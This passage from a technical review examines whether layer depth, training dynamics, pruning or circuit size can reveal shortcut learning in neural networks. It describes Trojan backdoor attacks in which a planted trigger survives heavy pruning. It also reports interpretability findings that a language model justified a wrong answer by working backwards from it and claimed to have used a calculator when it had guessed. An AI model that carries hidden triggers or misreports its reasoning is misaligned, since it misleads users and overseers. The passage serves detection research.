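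The networks mostly encoded the shortcut before the last block, but the location depended on the shortcut and the network. When the shortcut was a digit blended into the corner of a photograph, the second and third blocks of a small vision transformer accounted for about 80% of the encoding, while the fourth block contributed most in the three convolutional networks. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, about 60% of the encoding occurred in the fifth block in all four networks.

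In pretrained networks fine-tuned on data where the shortcut was almost always present, the last block accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting. With the digit shortcut, for example, ResNet-18's error on clean images rose from 4.3% to 25.3%, but training only the last block on clean data removed about three quarters of the increase, so the earlier blocks must still have contained much of the information needed to recognise the objects.

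These findings are compatible with early peaks in prediction depth because the two methods measure different things. Prediction depth finds the layer where images with the same label start to look alike. Tsoy and Konstantinov measured how much the error changes when certain blocks learn from clean data instead. A white patch may already be detectable at the first layer, but a first layer trained on clean images would probably pass it on just as well, so their method would attribute little of the damage to that layer. Later layers still have to preserve the information, and the last one has to give it more weight than the core feature.

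The layers in which a shortcut shows up also depend on the type of shortcut. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) attached small classifiers to the layers of networks trained on chest X-rays. When faint noise across the whole image revealed the diagnosis, these classifiers were already far too confident in the earliest layers. When a small square revealed it instead, the excess confidence appeared mainly in later layers. Excess confidence in early layers can therefore be a reason to suspect a shortcut, but its absence does not rule one out.

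### Signals during training

Early training is not always a good guide to the final network either, because an early shortcut may be temporary or permanent. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), a network trained on coloured digits quickly learned to use colour but later relied mainly on the digit itself. By contrast, *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical task in which the spurious feature eventually suppresses the core feature.

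A network may also learn both features at the same time. Qiu and colleagues showed this with tasks that a network can learn in small steps, each building on the last. On these tasks, methods that use an early version of the network to find examples without the shortcut worked poorly. The examples they selected overlapped with the correct ones by less than 50%, measured as a share of all examples in either group. The researchers also found that networks often kept a spurious feature after learning the core feature, so a lasting early peak doesn't necessarily mean that the final answer depends on the spurious feature.

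In *Monitoring Shortcut Learning using Mutual Information*, Adnan, Ioannou and colleagues (2022) looked for a later sign, when a network starts to discard information about its input. They trained networks to distinguish odd digits from even ones, with a white patch on every even digit. The mutual information between the image and the network's internal representation first rose, then fell sharply. A network that relies on the patch can ignore almost everything else in the image. Loss on clean images began to rise after mutual information started to fall, which suggests that the network was first moving towards a more general solution.

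The signal was weaker when only some of the even digits had a patch. The mutual information fell less sharply, though it still ended lower than without a shortcut. The method is also hard to apply to ordinary networks because the calculation requires a theoretical model of infinitely wide networks, and the researchers estimated only an upper limit on the mutual information.

Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, tried to predict a failure before it happened. Small convolutional networks learned to sort digits into two groups, with one coloured pixel that revealed the correct group. A simple classifier used nine measurements from the previous 100 training steps, including loss, confidence and the size of weight changes, to predict whether a lasting gap between accuracy with and without the pixel would appear within the next 200 steps.

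The classifier was right 74% of the time on new training runs, compared with 50% for guessing. On runs where no gap appeared, it gave a false warning about 3% of the time. When Monin applied it to a fully connected network without retraining it, its accuracy fell to 58%. A version that used only confidence and the uncertainty of the predictions reached 65% there. However, Monin needed images without the pixel to train the classifier. Monin also excluded runs in which the gap appeared too soon, so the experiment does not cover shortcuts that a network learns almost immediately.

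### Early layers in language models

An early answer is harder to interpret in a language model. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that early layers tend to favour common words or word fragments, which later layers replace with ones that fit the context. These early guesses are a normal part of the computation. Prediction depth ignores guesses that later change, but if a common word turns out to be right, its depth could be low even though the model took no shortcut.

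A shortcut can also affect the answer in a model's late layers. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify film reviews after inserting one actor's name into some positive reviews and another's into some negative ones. Early layers added information to the representation of the name, but attention heads near the end of the network, which move information between words, turned that information into a positive or negative label. Misleading names lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average, but by 6 when these heads were disabled.

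Eshuijs and colleagues call the model's decision premature because the name pushes the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. "Premature" here refers to position in the text, not to early layers. They used the late attention heads to build a detector that scores each word by how much label information the heads take from it. The detector separated the inserted names from random names more clearly than two standard methods did.

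*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also finds a shortcut well beyond the first layers. It examines a language model that had memorised answers to some maths benchmark questions and learned to recall them during reinforcement learning. The recall required both layers 18 to 20 and layers 21 and 22. A monitor that only checked whether the answer had settled in the first few layers would probably have missed both this shortcut and the actors' names.

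## What does pruning reveal about shortcuts?

A shortcut that depends on late layers may still need very few weights in each of them. Researchers can look for such a small solution by *pruning* the network, or setting some of its weights to zero, and then measuring what it can still do. If a tiny part of the network is enough to reach the same test score, the network may be relying on something simple.

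### How pruning works

*Magnitude pruning* removes the weights closest to zero, on the assumption that they contribute least. In the iterative version that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Quarantine*, researchers train a network, remove the smallest 20% of its remaining weights, reset the others to their starting values and repeat. About 11% of the weights are left after 10 rounds, and about 1% after 20.

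Alternatively, researchers can learn which weights to keep. A *mask* is a list of ones and zeros that marks each weight as kept or removed. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, explain a common way to find one. They freeze the trained weights, give each weight i an adjustable score π_i, and minimise:

prediction loss + α Σ π_i

The second term penalizes keeping weights, with strength α, so a weight's score stays high only if the weight reduces the prediction loss. At the end, the researchers remove the weights with low scores.

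Some researchers then retrain the remaining weights. This usually improves accuracy, but the network may learn something new. Without retraining, anything the pruned network can do must come from the original weights and the choice of mask.

A plot of accuracy against sparsity is often nearly flat at first and then drops. *Prune potential* measures how far a network can be pruned before its performance suffers too much. *Lost in Pruning* (2021) reports that prune potential was higher on ordinary test images than on out-of-distribution ones, so a curve based on an ordinary test set can make pruning look safer than it is.

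If a shortcut is simpler than the intended task, a network relying on the shortcut should still work after heavier pruning than one doing the intended task. For example, Scimeca and colleagues' smallest networks had about 1,200 weights for colour and 17,600 for shape. Suppose one network with 100,000 weights used colour and another of the same size used shape. If pruning found the smallest solution for each, it could remove 98.8% of the colour network's weights but only 82.4% of the shape network's.

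Researchers could test this directly by training two networks of the same design, confirming with an out-of-distribution test that only one uses a shortcut, and pruning both in the same way. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no such comparison. The existing evidence is mostly about which behaviour survives pruning in a single network.

### A planted shortcut that outlasts the task

The closest test comes from research on *Trojan attacks*. An attacker adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images and labels them all as one target class. The trained network classifies normal images correctly but assigns the target class to any image with the trigger. So it has learned both a shortcut and the intended task.

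Chen and colleagues pruned such a network, a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, using only the poisoned training data. After they removed more than 99.97% of the weights, the trigger still worked about as well as in the full network, but accuracy on normal images was close to chance.

These two results would also fit a network that gave every image the target label. But Chen and colleagues reconstructed the trigger from the pruned network, which suggests that the network still responded specifically to the trigger.

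They also needed a way to find the right level of sparsity without knowing the trigger. At each level, they trained the pruned network for ten more steps, then followed a straight line between its weights before and after this training. Their score was how far the training error along that line rose above the average error at its two ends. The score should be near zero if there is no trigger. In their example, it peaked at the extreme sparsity where the network still responded to the trigger but could no longer classify normal images.

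This is good evidence that a simple shortcut can survive heavier pruning than the intended solution. However, attackers choose triggers that networks can learn easily, and natural artifacts may be harder to learn. The full network also did the intended task well on normal images, so a shortcut that survives heavy pruning isn't necessarily all the network had learned.

### What a stable accuracy can hide

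With natural data, it is harder to tell what pruning has removed. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, trained 30 networks at each of several sparsity levels and compared them with 30 unpruned ones. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, overall accuracy fell slowly, but the effect on individual classes was uneven:

| Weights removed | Overall accuracy | Classes affected unevenly |
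|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.68% | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 |

The last column counts the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than overall accuracy. Some of these classes did relatively well, but the average loss was much larger than the average gain. Storing the weights as 8-bit integers instead of removing them affected only 119 classes in one version, so the damage also depends on how researchers simplify a network.

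Hooker and colleagues then looked for individual images on which the pruned and unpruned networks usually gave different answers. At 90% sparsity, these made up 10.27% of the ImageNet test images. Even the unpruned networks got only about 40% of them right.

If pruning left only a shortcut, the networks should disagree about images in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, but they can also disagree for other reasons. When 85 people examined a sample of the images, they judged that 20% of those the networks disagreed about had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. Images with several objects made up 59% of the first group and 40% of the second. Listing disagreements is therefore a useful way to look for shortcuts and requires no labels, but many of the listed images will be unusual for some other reason.

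Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020), in *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, studied a case with a known artifact. They trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%, so gender was a possible shortcut. Removing 95% of the weights reduced overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%, but the error rates changed more. The rates after pruning in this table follow from the relative changes that the researchers report:

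| | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Other men labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% |
| Other women labelled blond | 4.12% | 4.38% |
| Blond men missed | 62.7% | 67.9% |
| Blond women missed | 19.1% | 26.8% |

Hooker and colleagues emphasise that pruning raised the false-positive rate by almost 50% for men but by only 6% for women. They conclude that pruning sacrifices performance on rare attributes to preserve the overall score.

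The unpruned networks already missed most blond men, which fits a gender shortcut. Pruning raised both the share of blond men they missed and the share of other men they wrongly labelled blond, while the gap between the shares of blond men and blond women missed narrowed slightly, from 43.6 to 41.1 percentage points. If pruning had mainly preserved the rule that men are not blond, the networks should have wrongly labelled fewer men blond and missed many more of the blond men. Pruning made the errors less evenly distributed in some ways, but these figures do not show that the shortcut outlasted the intended solution.

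*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (Suwal, Clifford and colleagues, 2025) gives a more direct sign of a shift towards a shortcut. The researchers pruned and retrained a network on ten ImageNet classes. Its accuracy fell only from 84.15% to 83.99% with 70% of the weights removed. To see what the network relied on, they extracted the image patterns that mattered most for the class "parachute". With 10% or 20% of the weights removed, these were still mostly parachutes. From 30% onwards, the network relied increasingly on backgrounds and unrelated textures. However, this was a visual judgement about one class.

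*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) examined features inside language models, meaning patterns of activity that a separate network had learned to pick out. In three model families, rarely active features survived pruning much better than common ones. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that pruning can hurt performance on rare examples, because recognising an unusual example may depend on a combination of common features.

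### Separate neurons for core and spurious features

Pruning could separate a shortcut from the intended solution most cleanly if the two used different parts of the network. Qiu and colleagues found signs that they do, although their evidence comes from examining weights, not from pruning. They trained a two-layer network on strings of +1s and −1s, and late in training its 100 hidden neurons fell into two groups. One group had large weights on the core part of the string, and the other on the spurious part.

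Assigning neurons to a feature was harder with images, so Qiu and colleagues retrained only the last layer, once to predict the core feature and once to predict the spurious one. Very few neurons had large weights both times.

Whether the network kept the spurious feature depended on how reliable it was. When the two features agreed 90% of the time, the spurious neurons kept their large weights, but when they agreed only about 60% of the time, these weights shrank. A simplified version of the loss helps to explain why a strong correlation preserves them:

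loss = −λ log φ(c + s) − (1 − λ) log φ(c − s)

Here c and s are the strengths of the core and spurious parts of the network, λ is how often the two features agree, and φ converts the total into a probability for the correct label. If λ is 0.9 and c is 3, the loss is about 0.049 without the spurious part (s = 0) and 0.029 with a moderate one (s = 1). The spurious part makes the network more confident on nine examples out of ten, and the core part is strong enough that the network still classifies the tenth correctly. Removing the spurious part would raise the loss, so training tends to keep it, even though the network can now get the right answers without it.

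This could cause false alarms in a pruning test. Magnitude pruning keeps large weights, so it might preserve spurious neurons even in a network that has learned the intended solution.

### Finding the intended solution in a biased network

In *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* (2021), Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues used pruning to find the intended solution inside a network that relied on a shortcut. They trained the network on ten classes of digits whose colours correlated with their labels. They then froze the weights and learned which ones to prune using images from the test conditions, where colour was no longer a reliable clue. The resulting subnetwork relied much less on colour to recognise digits, so the biased network must have contained useful information about shape.

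In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) did this without a balanced training set. Their method removes whole neurons or filters and leaves the other weights unchanged. While learning which ones to remove, it gives more weight to images that go against the shortcut and penalises information about the spurious feature in the network's internal activity.

On digits with coloured backgrounds, where colour matched the label in 99% of the training images, removing 21% of the weights raised accuracy on balanced test images from 88.9% to 96.1%. When colour matched in 99.7% of the training images, removing 35% of the weights raised accuracy from 66.1% to 90.8%. On the CelebA hair task, the best mask removed 68% of the weights, and accuracy rose from 76.5% to 89.7%.

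The pruned networks were sparser than the originals but relied less on the shortcut, so high sparsity alone is not evidence of a shortcut. The improvement depended heavily on which weights were removed. When De Moura Matos and colleagues used magnitude pruning on the coloured digits instead, accuracy never rose above that of the unpruned network.

Their method needs labels showing which training images go against the shortcut, although a version that guessed the labels from the mistakes of a briefly trained network reached 87.5% on CelebA. Le and colleagues also avoid these labels. They noticed that a network trained to recognise blond hair also grouped images by attributes such as age and beards. Their method, PRUSC, clusters the images using the network's last hidden layer. It then learns a mask that brings images of the same class closer together while breaking up clusters that probably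 come from a spurious attribute.

Le and colleagues tested PRUSC on images of celebrity faces, skin lesions, and birds against land or water. They scored each network by its accuracy on the group of images where it did worst. PRUSC beat every other method they tested that didn't use group labels, and on two of the three datasets it had the best score of all the methods. But a cluster could also reflect a real difference within a class, such as two kinds of skin lesion, and the method might then discard useful information.

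A mask can't recover features the network never learned. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) tried Zhang and colleagues' method on pairs of stacked images in which the simpler image always predicted the label. The network had completely ignored the other image, and the subnetworks did no better than chance when the simple image was uninformative. This failure could be a sign that the network had learned only the shortcut, but a mask search may also fail for other reasons. De Moura Matos and colleagues used small photographs in which the type of image corruption matched the label 99% of the time. Their mask lowered average accuracy from 26.9% to 23.1%, but retraining the same subnetwork raised it to 42.4%.

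### The mask depends on the data

Chen and colleagues' pruned network kept the shortcut but lost the intended solution. Pruning removed much of the shortcut from De Moura Matos and colleagues' networks and left much of the intended solution. The full networks differed, but so did the pruning criteria, which matter because a learned mask preserves whatever lowers the loss on the data used to learn it.

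Suppose a network trained on the stars and moons had one part that used location and another that used shape. If researchers learned a mask from the original images, they could remove the whole shape part without losing accuracy, because every star is in a star corner. If they learned the mask from images with random locations, they would need to keep the shape part, because location would no longer help. The full network would be the same in both cases, so neither mask would show which part normally determined its answers.

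Park, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning*, analysed this problem mathematically. In their example, a core feature always matches the label, and each of many spurious features matches it with probability p. A simple linear classifier has already learned some weight for each feature, and the researchers look for a mask. They derive an upper limit on the classifier's error, which falls as this quantity grows:

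π_core + (2p − 1) Σ α_i π_i

Here π_core and π_i are the probabilities that the mask keeps the core weight and the i-th spurious weight, and α_i is the size of that spurious weight relative to the core weight. If p is 0.95 in training, the factor 2p − 1 is 0.9, so keeping a spurious weight helps almost as much as keeping a core weight of the same size. In a balanced test set, p is 0.5 and the factor is zero, so only the core weight helps, but the training data doesn't show this.

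The formula concerns limits on the error and not the error itself. Still, Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with coloured digits. They compared an unpruned network with two pruned and retrained ones. One used Zhang and colleagues' method with a mask learned from the ordinary training loss. The other used Park and colleagues' own method, which first finds likely counterexamples from the mistakes of a deliberately biased network, then gives them more weight in both pruning and retraining. The table shows accuracy on balanced test images:

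| Counterexamples in training | No pruning | Ordinary mask | Reweighted mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 62.4% | 61.0% | 93.4% |
| 1% | 81.7% | 80.4% | 96.0% |
| 2% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 97.2% |
| 5% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 98.0% |

The ordinary mask did not help at any level. Reweighting explains only part of the improvement in the last column. In a separate comparison with 1% counterexamples and a weaker training method, accuracy was 43.1% with neither reweighting nor pruning, 73.2% with reweighting alone and 84.8% with both.

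A mask can be useful beyond the data used to choose it. *Evaluating Lottery Tickets Under Distributional Shifts* (2019) found that subnetworks chosen by iterative magnitude pruning on one kind of text could still be useful on another. But the subnetworks were retrained, so the result is mainly about which connections are worth training and is weaker evidence about what a finished network does.

A learned mask may also introduce behavior that the full network does not have. Choosing a mask for a network with a million weights means making a million yes-or-no decisions, which is itself a form of learning. *Debiasing surgeon* (2024) notes that earlier researchers could select subnetworks that avoid biased features even before training. If a mask search succeeded almost as well on an untrained network, a small surviving subnetwork would be weak evidence about what the trained network had learned.

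The dependence on data would also complicate the missing direct test. Suppose researchers trained one network on digits with matching colours and another on digits with random colours, then pruned each with its own training data. The first network would probably survive heavier pruning. But so would a network that had learned both shape and colour, if it were pruned on digits with matching colours, because the mask would only have to preserve colour. Pruning both networks on digits with random colours would remove this ambiguity, but the network that relied on colour would do badly on those images even before pruning, so the researchers would already know about the shortcut.

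## Do shortcuts have smaller circuits?

Pruning shows what a network can still do after losing most of its weights. Researchers who study circuits try to find which parts of a network produce a particular behaviour, and how. If a shortcut is simpler than the intended solution, its circuit might well have fewer parts. Researchers have traced several shortcuts inside networks, but in none of the cases below did the number of parts reveal the shortcut. People found it by working out what the parts were doing or by noticing something odd in the model's behaviour.

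### How researchers find a circuit

Researchers begin with a behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out, and a metric for how strongly the model shows it. For example, a language model should continue "The teachers" with "are", not "is". A suitable metric, m, is the log probability of "are" minus the log probability of "is".

They then interfere with parts of the network and see how much the metric changes. *Ablating* a part means replacing its activity with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average over many inputs. *Patching* means replacing it with the activity that the same part had on a different input. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the effect of patching a part *a* as:

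effect = m(x, with *a* set to its value on x′) − m(x)

If x is "The teacher" and x′ is "The teachers", a large effect means that this one part strongly influences the choice of verb.

Testing every part separately would take too long in most networks. Marks and colleagues use gradients to estimate all the effects at once, then keep the parts whose estimated effects exceed a threshold. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead learn a mask, much as in pruning. They look for the smallest set of parts that keeps the loss on a task at 0.15 while every other part is frozen at its average activity.

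A good circuit should meet three criteria. *Faithfulness* is the share of the behaviour that the circuit reproduces without the rest of the network. Marks and colleagues calculate it as:

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the metric with everything outside the circuit ablated, m(M) is the metric for the full model, and m(∅) is the metric with everything ablated. If these are 4, 5 and 1, faithfulness is 3/4.

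*Completeness* means the circuit includes everything that contributes to the behaviour. Researchers test it by ablating the circuit, after which the rest of the network should no longer produce the behaviour. *Minimality* means the circuit has no unnecessary parts.

A circuit can be faithful and minimal without being complete. Suppose two parts of a network each detect plural nouns, and either one is enough to choose the right verb. A circuit with only one of them would choose the right verb and contain nothing unnecessary, but it would be incomplete because the network could still choose the right verb using the other part.

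### A bracket counter that takes an average

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers, the usual type of language model, on Python code. They forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each neuron had few connections to trace. They searched for circuits for 20 simple tasks and figured out by hand how three of these circuits worked.

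One circuit determines whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark, using roughly the method a programmer would. It has 12 nodes, which are neurons or similar small units, and 9 edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another classifies it as single or double. An attention head later finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

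Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. Its simplified form has 7 nodes and 4 edges. It detects opening brackets, and an attention head averages the detector's activity over all the preceding text. A second head checks whether this average is high enough to indicate a list inside another list.

However, the circuit averages opening brackets instead of counting them, so a long nested list can look less nested than a short flat one. One opening bracket among 10 words and symbols gives an average of 0.1, while two among 40 give 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets, and that an unmatched bracket in a comment would make it close a flat list with too many.

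Both predictions were correct. Long lists caused errors in the full model, the isolated circuit, and ordinary dense models of similar ability. The averaging rule is therefore a shortcut that works for lists of typical length, and it is apparently not unique to sparse models.

Circuit size would not have revealed this weakness. Both circuits are tiny, and having 4 edges instead of 9 does not suggest that one rule will fail on long inputs. The researchers found the weakness by working out how the circuits do the calculation. This took about a day per circuit, and they had chosen these circuits because they looked simple. They then knew which out-of-distribution test to run without having to guess the shortcut first.

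### When most of the circuit is the shortcut

Marks and colleagues used a circuit to remove a shortcut from a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

The classifier used the activity of a small Pythia language model. Single neurons in such models are often hard to interpret, so the researchers trained *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks that represent a layer's activity as a combination of a few *features* from a large set. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning.

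The classifier's circuit contained 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the text that activated it most and at the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the task. Some of these, for example, promoted words associated with women in biographies of women. The researchers removed the 55 features and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses:

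| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Accuracy for gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier's answers matched gender much more often than profession. After the researchers removed the features, its answers matched gender only slightly more often than chance. Retraining it on the original, unbalanced data then made it almost as good as a classifier trained on balanced data.

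Here the circuit had 55 irrelevant features and 12 others, so anyone who assumed the shortcut was the smaller part would have kept the wrong features. A rule that is short to state can involve many features. Gender is a simple concept, but the model may have separate features for pronouns, first names and words for relatives.

When Marks and colleagues removed the 55 features, though, they left the rest of the model in place, including everything outside the circuit. So the numbers aren't a comparison of two complete circuits, and the experiment doesn't show that 12 features are enough to recognise a profession.

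The method also depended on people knowing what the task was about. As a check, the researchers used the balanced data to find the 55 features that contributed most to accuracy for gender. Removing these gave the same accuracy for profession as removing the features people chose, 88.5%, but only 62.9% in the worst group. Choosing features by human judgement therefore worked at least as well here, and it didn't require balanced data.

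### A few attention heads for an actor's name

Eshuijs and colleagues also isolated a circuit for the actors' names they had inserted into film reviews. They compared GPT-2's activity on a review containing the misleading name with its activity on the same review containing a random name. The difference came mainly from the first layer of neurons and a few late attention heads, one of which mattered much more than the others.

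To test the circuit, they gave the model positive reviews with random names but patched in the circuit's activity from the versions with the misleading name. Accuracy fell by 11.0 percentage points, compared with 19.5 points when the misleading name was in the review itself. The circuit reproduced a little more than half of the effect, so the rest must have come through other paths in the model.

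Disabling the late heads removed most of the harm from misleading names but changed accuracy on reviews with their original names by less than one point. These heads were therefore important for the shortcut but hardly necessary for judging ordinary reviews.

The method made it likely that this circuit would be small. The two versions of each review differed only in the name, so comparing them excluded most of what the model did with the other words. To find out whether the circuit was unusually small, the researchers would have needed to compare it with a circuit for judging reviews by their content, found in the same way. They also already knew about the shortcut, because they had introduced it themselves.

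### Counting minus signs and working backwards

Sometimes researchers recognise a shortcut without isolating a circuit at all. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, trained transformers to work out the values of variables from a list of clauses in random order, such as:

a = +1; d = −c; b = −a; c = b

The intended solution is to follow the chain. In the example, *a* is 1, so *b* is −1, *c* is also −1, and *d* is 1. But a quicker way to find the last variable, which is the only one that appears just once, is to count all the minus signs. The variable is 1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd. The example has two minus signs, so *d* must be 1.

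With chains of 12 variables, transformers trained from scratch learned the last variable before almost all the others. A model that followed the chain should learn it last. The researchers inferred that the models were probably counting minus signs. This shortcut would fail if a prompt repeated a clause or contained two separate chains.

They then trained models on the first five variables and the last one, and tested them on the variables in between. These models did worse on the next variables in the chain than models trained on only the first five, despite having more information. When the training covered all 12 variables, accuracy on the last one fell again before rising with the rest, apparently because the models gave up the shortcut. Pretrained models seemed to avoid the shortcut altogether.

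Counting signs probably takes fewer successive steps than following 12 links, so this task would be good for comparing the sizes of the two solutions' circuits. But Zhang, Backurs and colleagues did not isolate a circuit for either solution. Their evidence for the shortcut was the strange order in which the models learned the variables.

How a large language model reaches an answer may tell us more about whether it took a shortcut than the number of parts it uses. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using *attribution graphs*, which show how features influence one another and the answer on a single prompt. The educational company DeepLearning.AI describes one of the paper's cases in *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*. The model received a difficult maths problem and a proposed solution to check.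 Its written reasoning justified the solution, which was wrong, but the graph showed that the model had worked backwards from it instead of solving the problem.

If the last step is to multiply a number by 5 and the proposed answer is 4, a model can work backwards to 0.8 and present it as the result of the earlier steps. In a graph, the suspicious sign would be that the proposed answer influences an intermediate result that should depend only on the problem. The circuit doesn't have to be small, because working backwards also takes calculation.

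Without the proposed solution, the model claimed to have used a calculator, but the graph showed that it had guessed. A guess may well involve even less computation than working backwards, so ranking answers by circuit size would not necessarily flag the hinted one as suspicious.

Graphs of this kind also take time to interpret. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic estimates that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. A count that identified suspicious circuits automatically would therefore be very useful, but only if it were reliable.

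### Why the size of a circuit is hard to pin down

A circuit's size depends on how much of the behaviour it has to reproduce. Gao and colleagues could make their circuits as accurate as they liked by including more edges. Marks and colleagues chose a high threshold for one of their diagrams of verb agreement to leave fewer features to label. That circuit had 86 parts, but its faithfulness was only 0.21. Anyone comparing the sizes of two circuits would have to hold both to the same standard of faithfulness.

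The measured size of a circuit also depends on how hard researchers search. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits when they learned a mask than when they ranked parts by their estimated effect. Even with a learned mask, their first results were generally poor, but the results improved dramatically when they ran the search 256 times with different settings for each task and model. As with description length, the measured size is an upper limit, so a large circuit may only mean that nobody has found a smaller one.

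The measured size of a circuit also depends on how researchers disable the other parts of the model. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model has to track whether a variable contains a set or a string. The prompts come in pairs with the same variable name but different types. If researchers patch activity from one prompt of a pair into the other, the name stays the same, so the parts that keep track of it seem irrelevant. If they instead ablate those parts by replacing their activity with an average over many programs, the model loses the name and fails. The circuit therefore appears smaller under patching than under ablation.

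Replacing parts with their average values may still be too lenient a test. A stricter method, *causal scrubbing*, requires a supposedly irrelevant part to be replaceable with any value it takes on other inputs. In early tests, Gao and colleagues found this requirement much harder to satisfy. When they instead ablated only the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, performance suffered severely.

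The same circuit can have different sizes depending on which edges are counted. The main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses 9. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 such edges, and parts omitted from the simplified description have another 1,217. The bracket circuit has fewer edges in its diagram than the string-closing circuit, but its main components have about seven times as many connections.

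### Neurons, features or weights

The choice of unit can change the measured size of a circuit by more than a factor of ten. In the verb agreement tasks, Marks and colleagues explained most of the Pythia model's performance with fewer than 100 features, but needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it.

This comparison favours features, as the researchers acknowledge. A sparse autoencoder does not reproduce a layer's activity exactly, and whatever it misses goes into an error term. The feature circuits include these error terms, and each counts as one part no matter how much information it contains. Removing them from the model's main stream of activity severely disrupted the model's performance.

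A more recent paper, however, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), reports that the neurons in a transformer's feedforward layers give circuits about as sparse as learned features do. Part of the disagreement may come from how Marks and colleagues define "neuron". They use the word for any single coordinate of the model's internal activity, including those that are not the output of a neuron in the usual sense.

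A single weight is an even smaller unit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary dense models. But the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each. It is unclear whether a shortcut that reuses existing weights should count as large, because it uses many of them, or small, because it adds few new ones.

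Larger models may share features in this way more often. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If shortcuts and intended solutions also share features, those features will count toward the size of both circuits, and the size of either circuit will be a poor measure of how much the model had to learn for it.

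Circuit size also depends on the type of network. Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on Python code and found that circuits in the sparse one were about 16 times smaller on average. A circuit that looks suspiciously small in one model could therefore be normal in another. Longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

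### More than one circuit for the same behaviour

All these choices could in principle be standardised, but a behaviour may still not have a single circuit. In Gao and colleagues' bracket model, a later attention layer does nearly the same calculation as an earlier one and strengthens its result. The researchers removed the later layer from their description and increased the earlier signal to make up for it. Without this manual step, the circuit would have been larger. They think the duplication is harmless, but warn that such adjustments can hide other things the removed parts do.

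Redundancy is a bigger problem when one route is a shortcut and the other is the intended solution. If a network can recognise stars by either location or shape, a search for the smallest circuit on the original images will probably find the location route, for the same reason a pruning mask would. The small circuit then shows that the network contains a shortcut, but not that the network depends on it.

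A completeness test can catch this error. If researchers ablate the location route and the network still classifies the original images correctly, the circuit was not the whole explanation. If accuracy collapses, the network depends on that route. Neither result shows whether location is a legitimate basis for the answer, so researchers still have to identify what the route responds to.

As with pruning, a direct test would compare a network that uses a known shortcut with one that performs the intended task. Researchers would have to use the same kind of unit, ablation method and required faithfulness when searching for circuits in both networks. None of the studies above made this comparison. Even if the shortcut circuits were smaller, the result would apply only to networks and tasks similar to those tested.

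### Structure other than size

Size is not the only property of a network's structure that might reveal a shortcut. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, looked at which neurons tend to be active together. They defined the distance between two neurons as:

distance = 1 − correlation between their activities

They then connected the closest neurons first and gradually allowed longer connections. Loops of connected neurons formed, then disappeared as further connections filled them in. The researchers measured how long the loops lasted on average, on the theory that a shortcut creates an unusually direct path of neurons that are active together.

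They tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with almost invisible changes, designed to make a network learn the changes instead of the objects. They trained 70 networks for each of six ways of making these changes, and another 70 on the original photographs. In all six cases, the average duration of the loops differed significantly from that of the networks trained on the original photographs.

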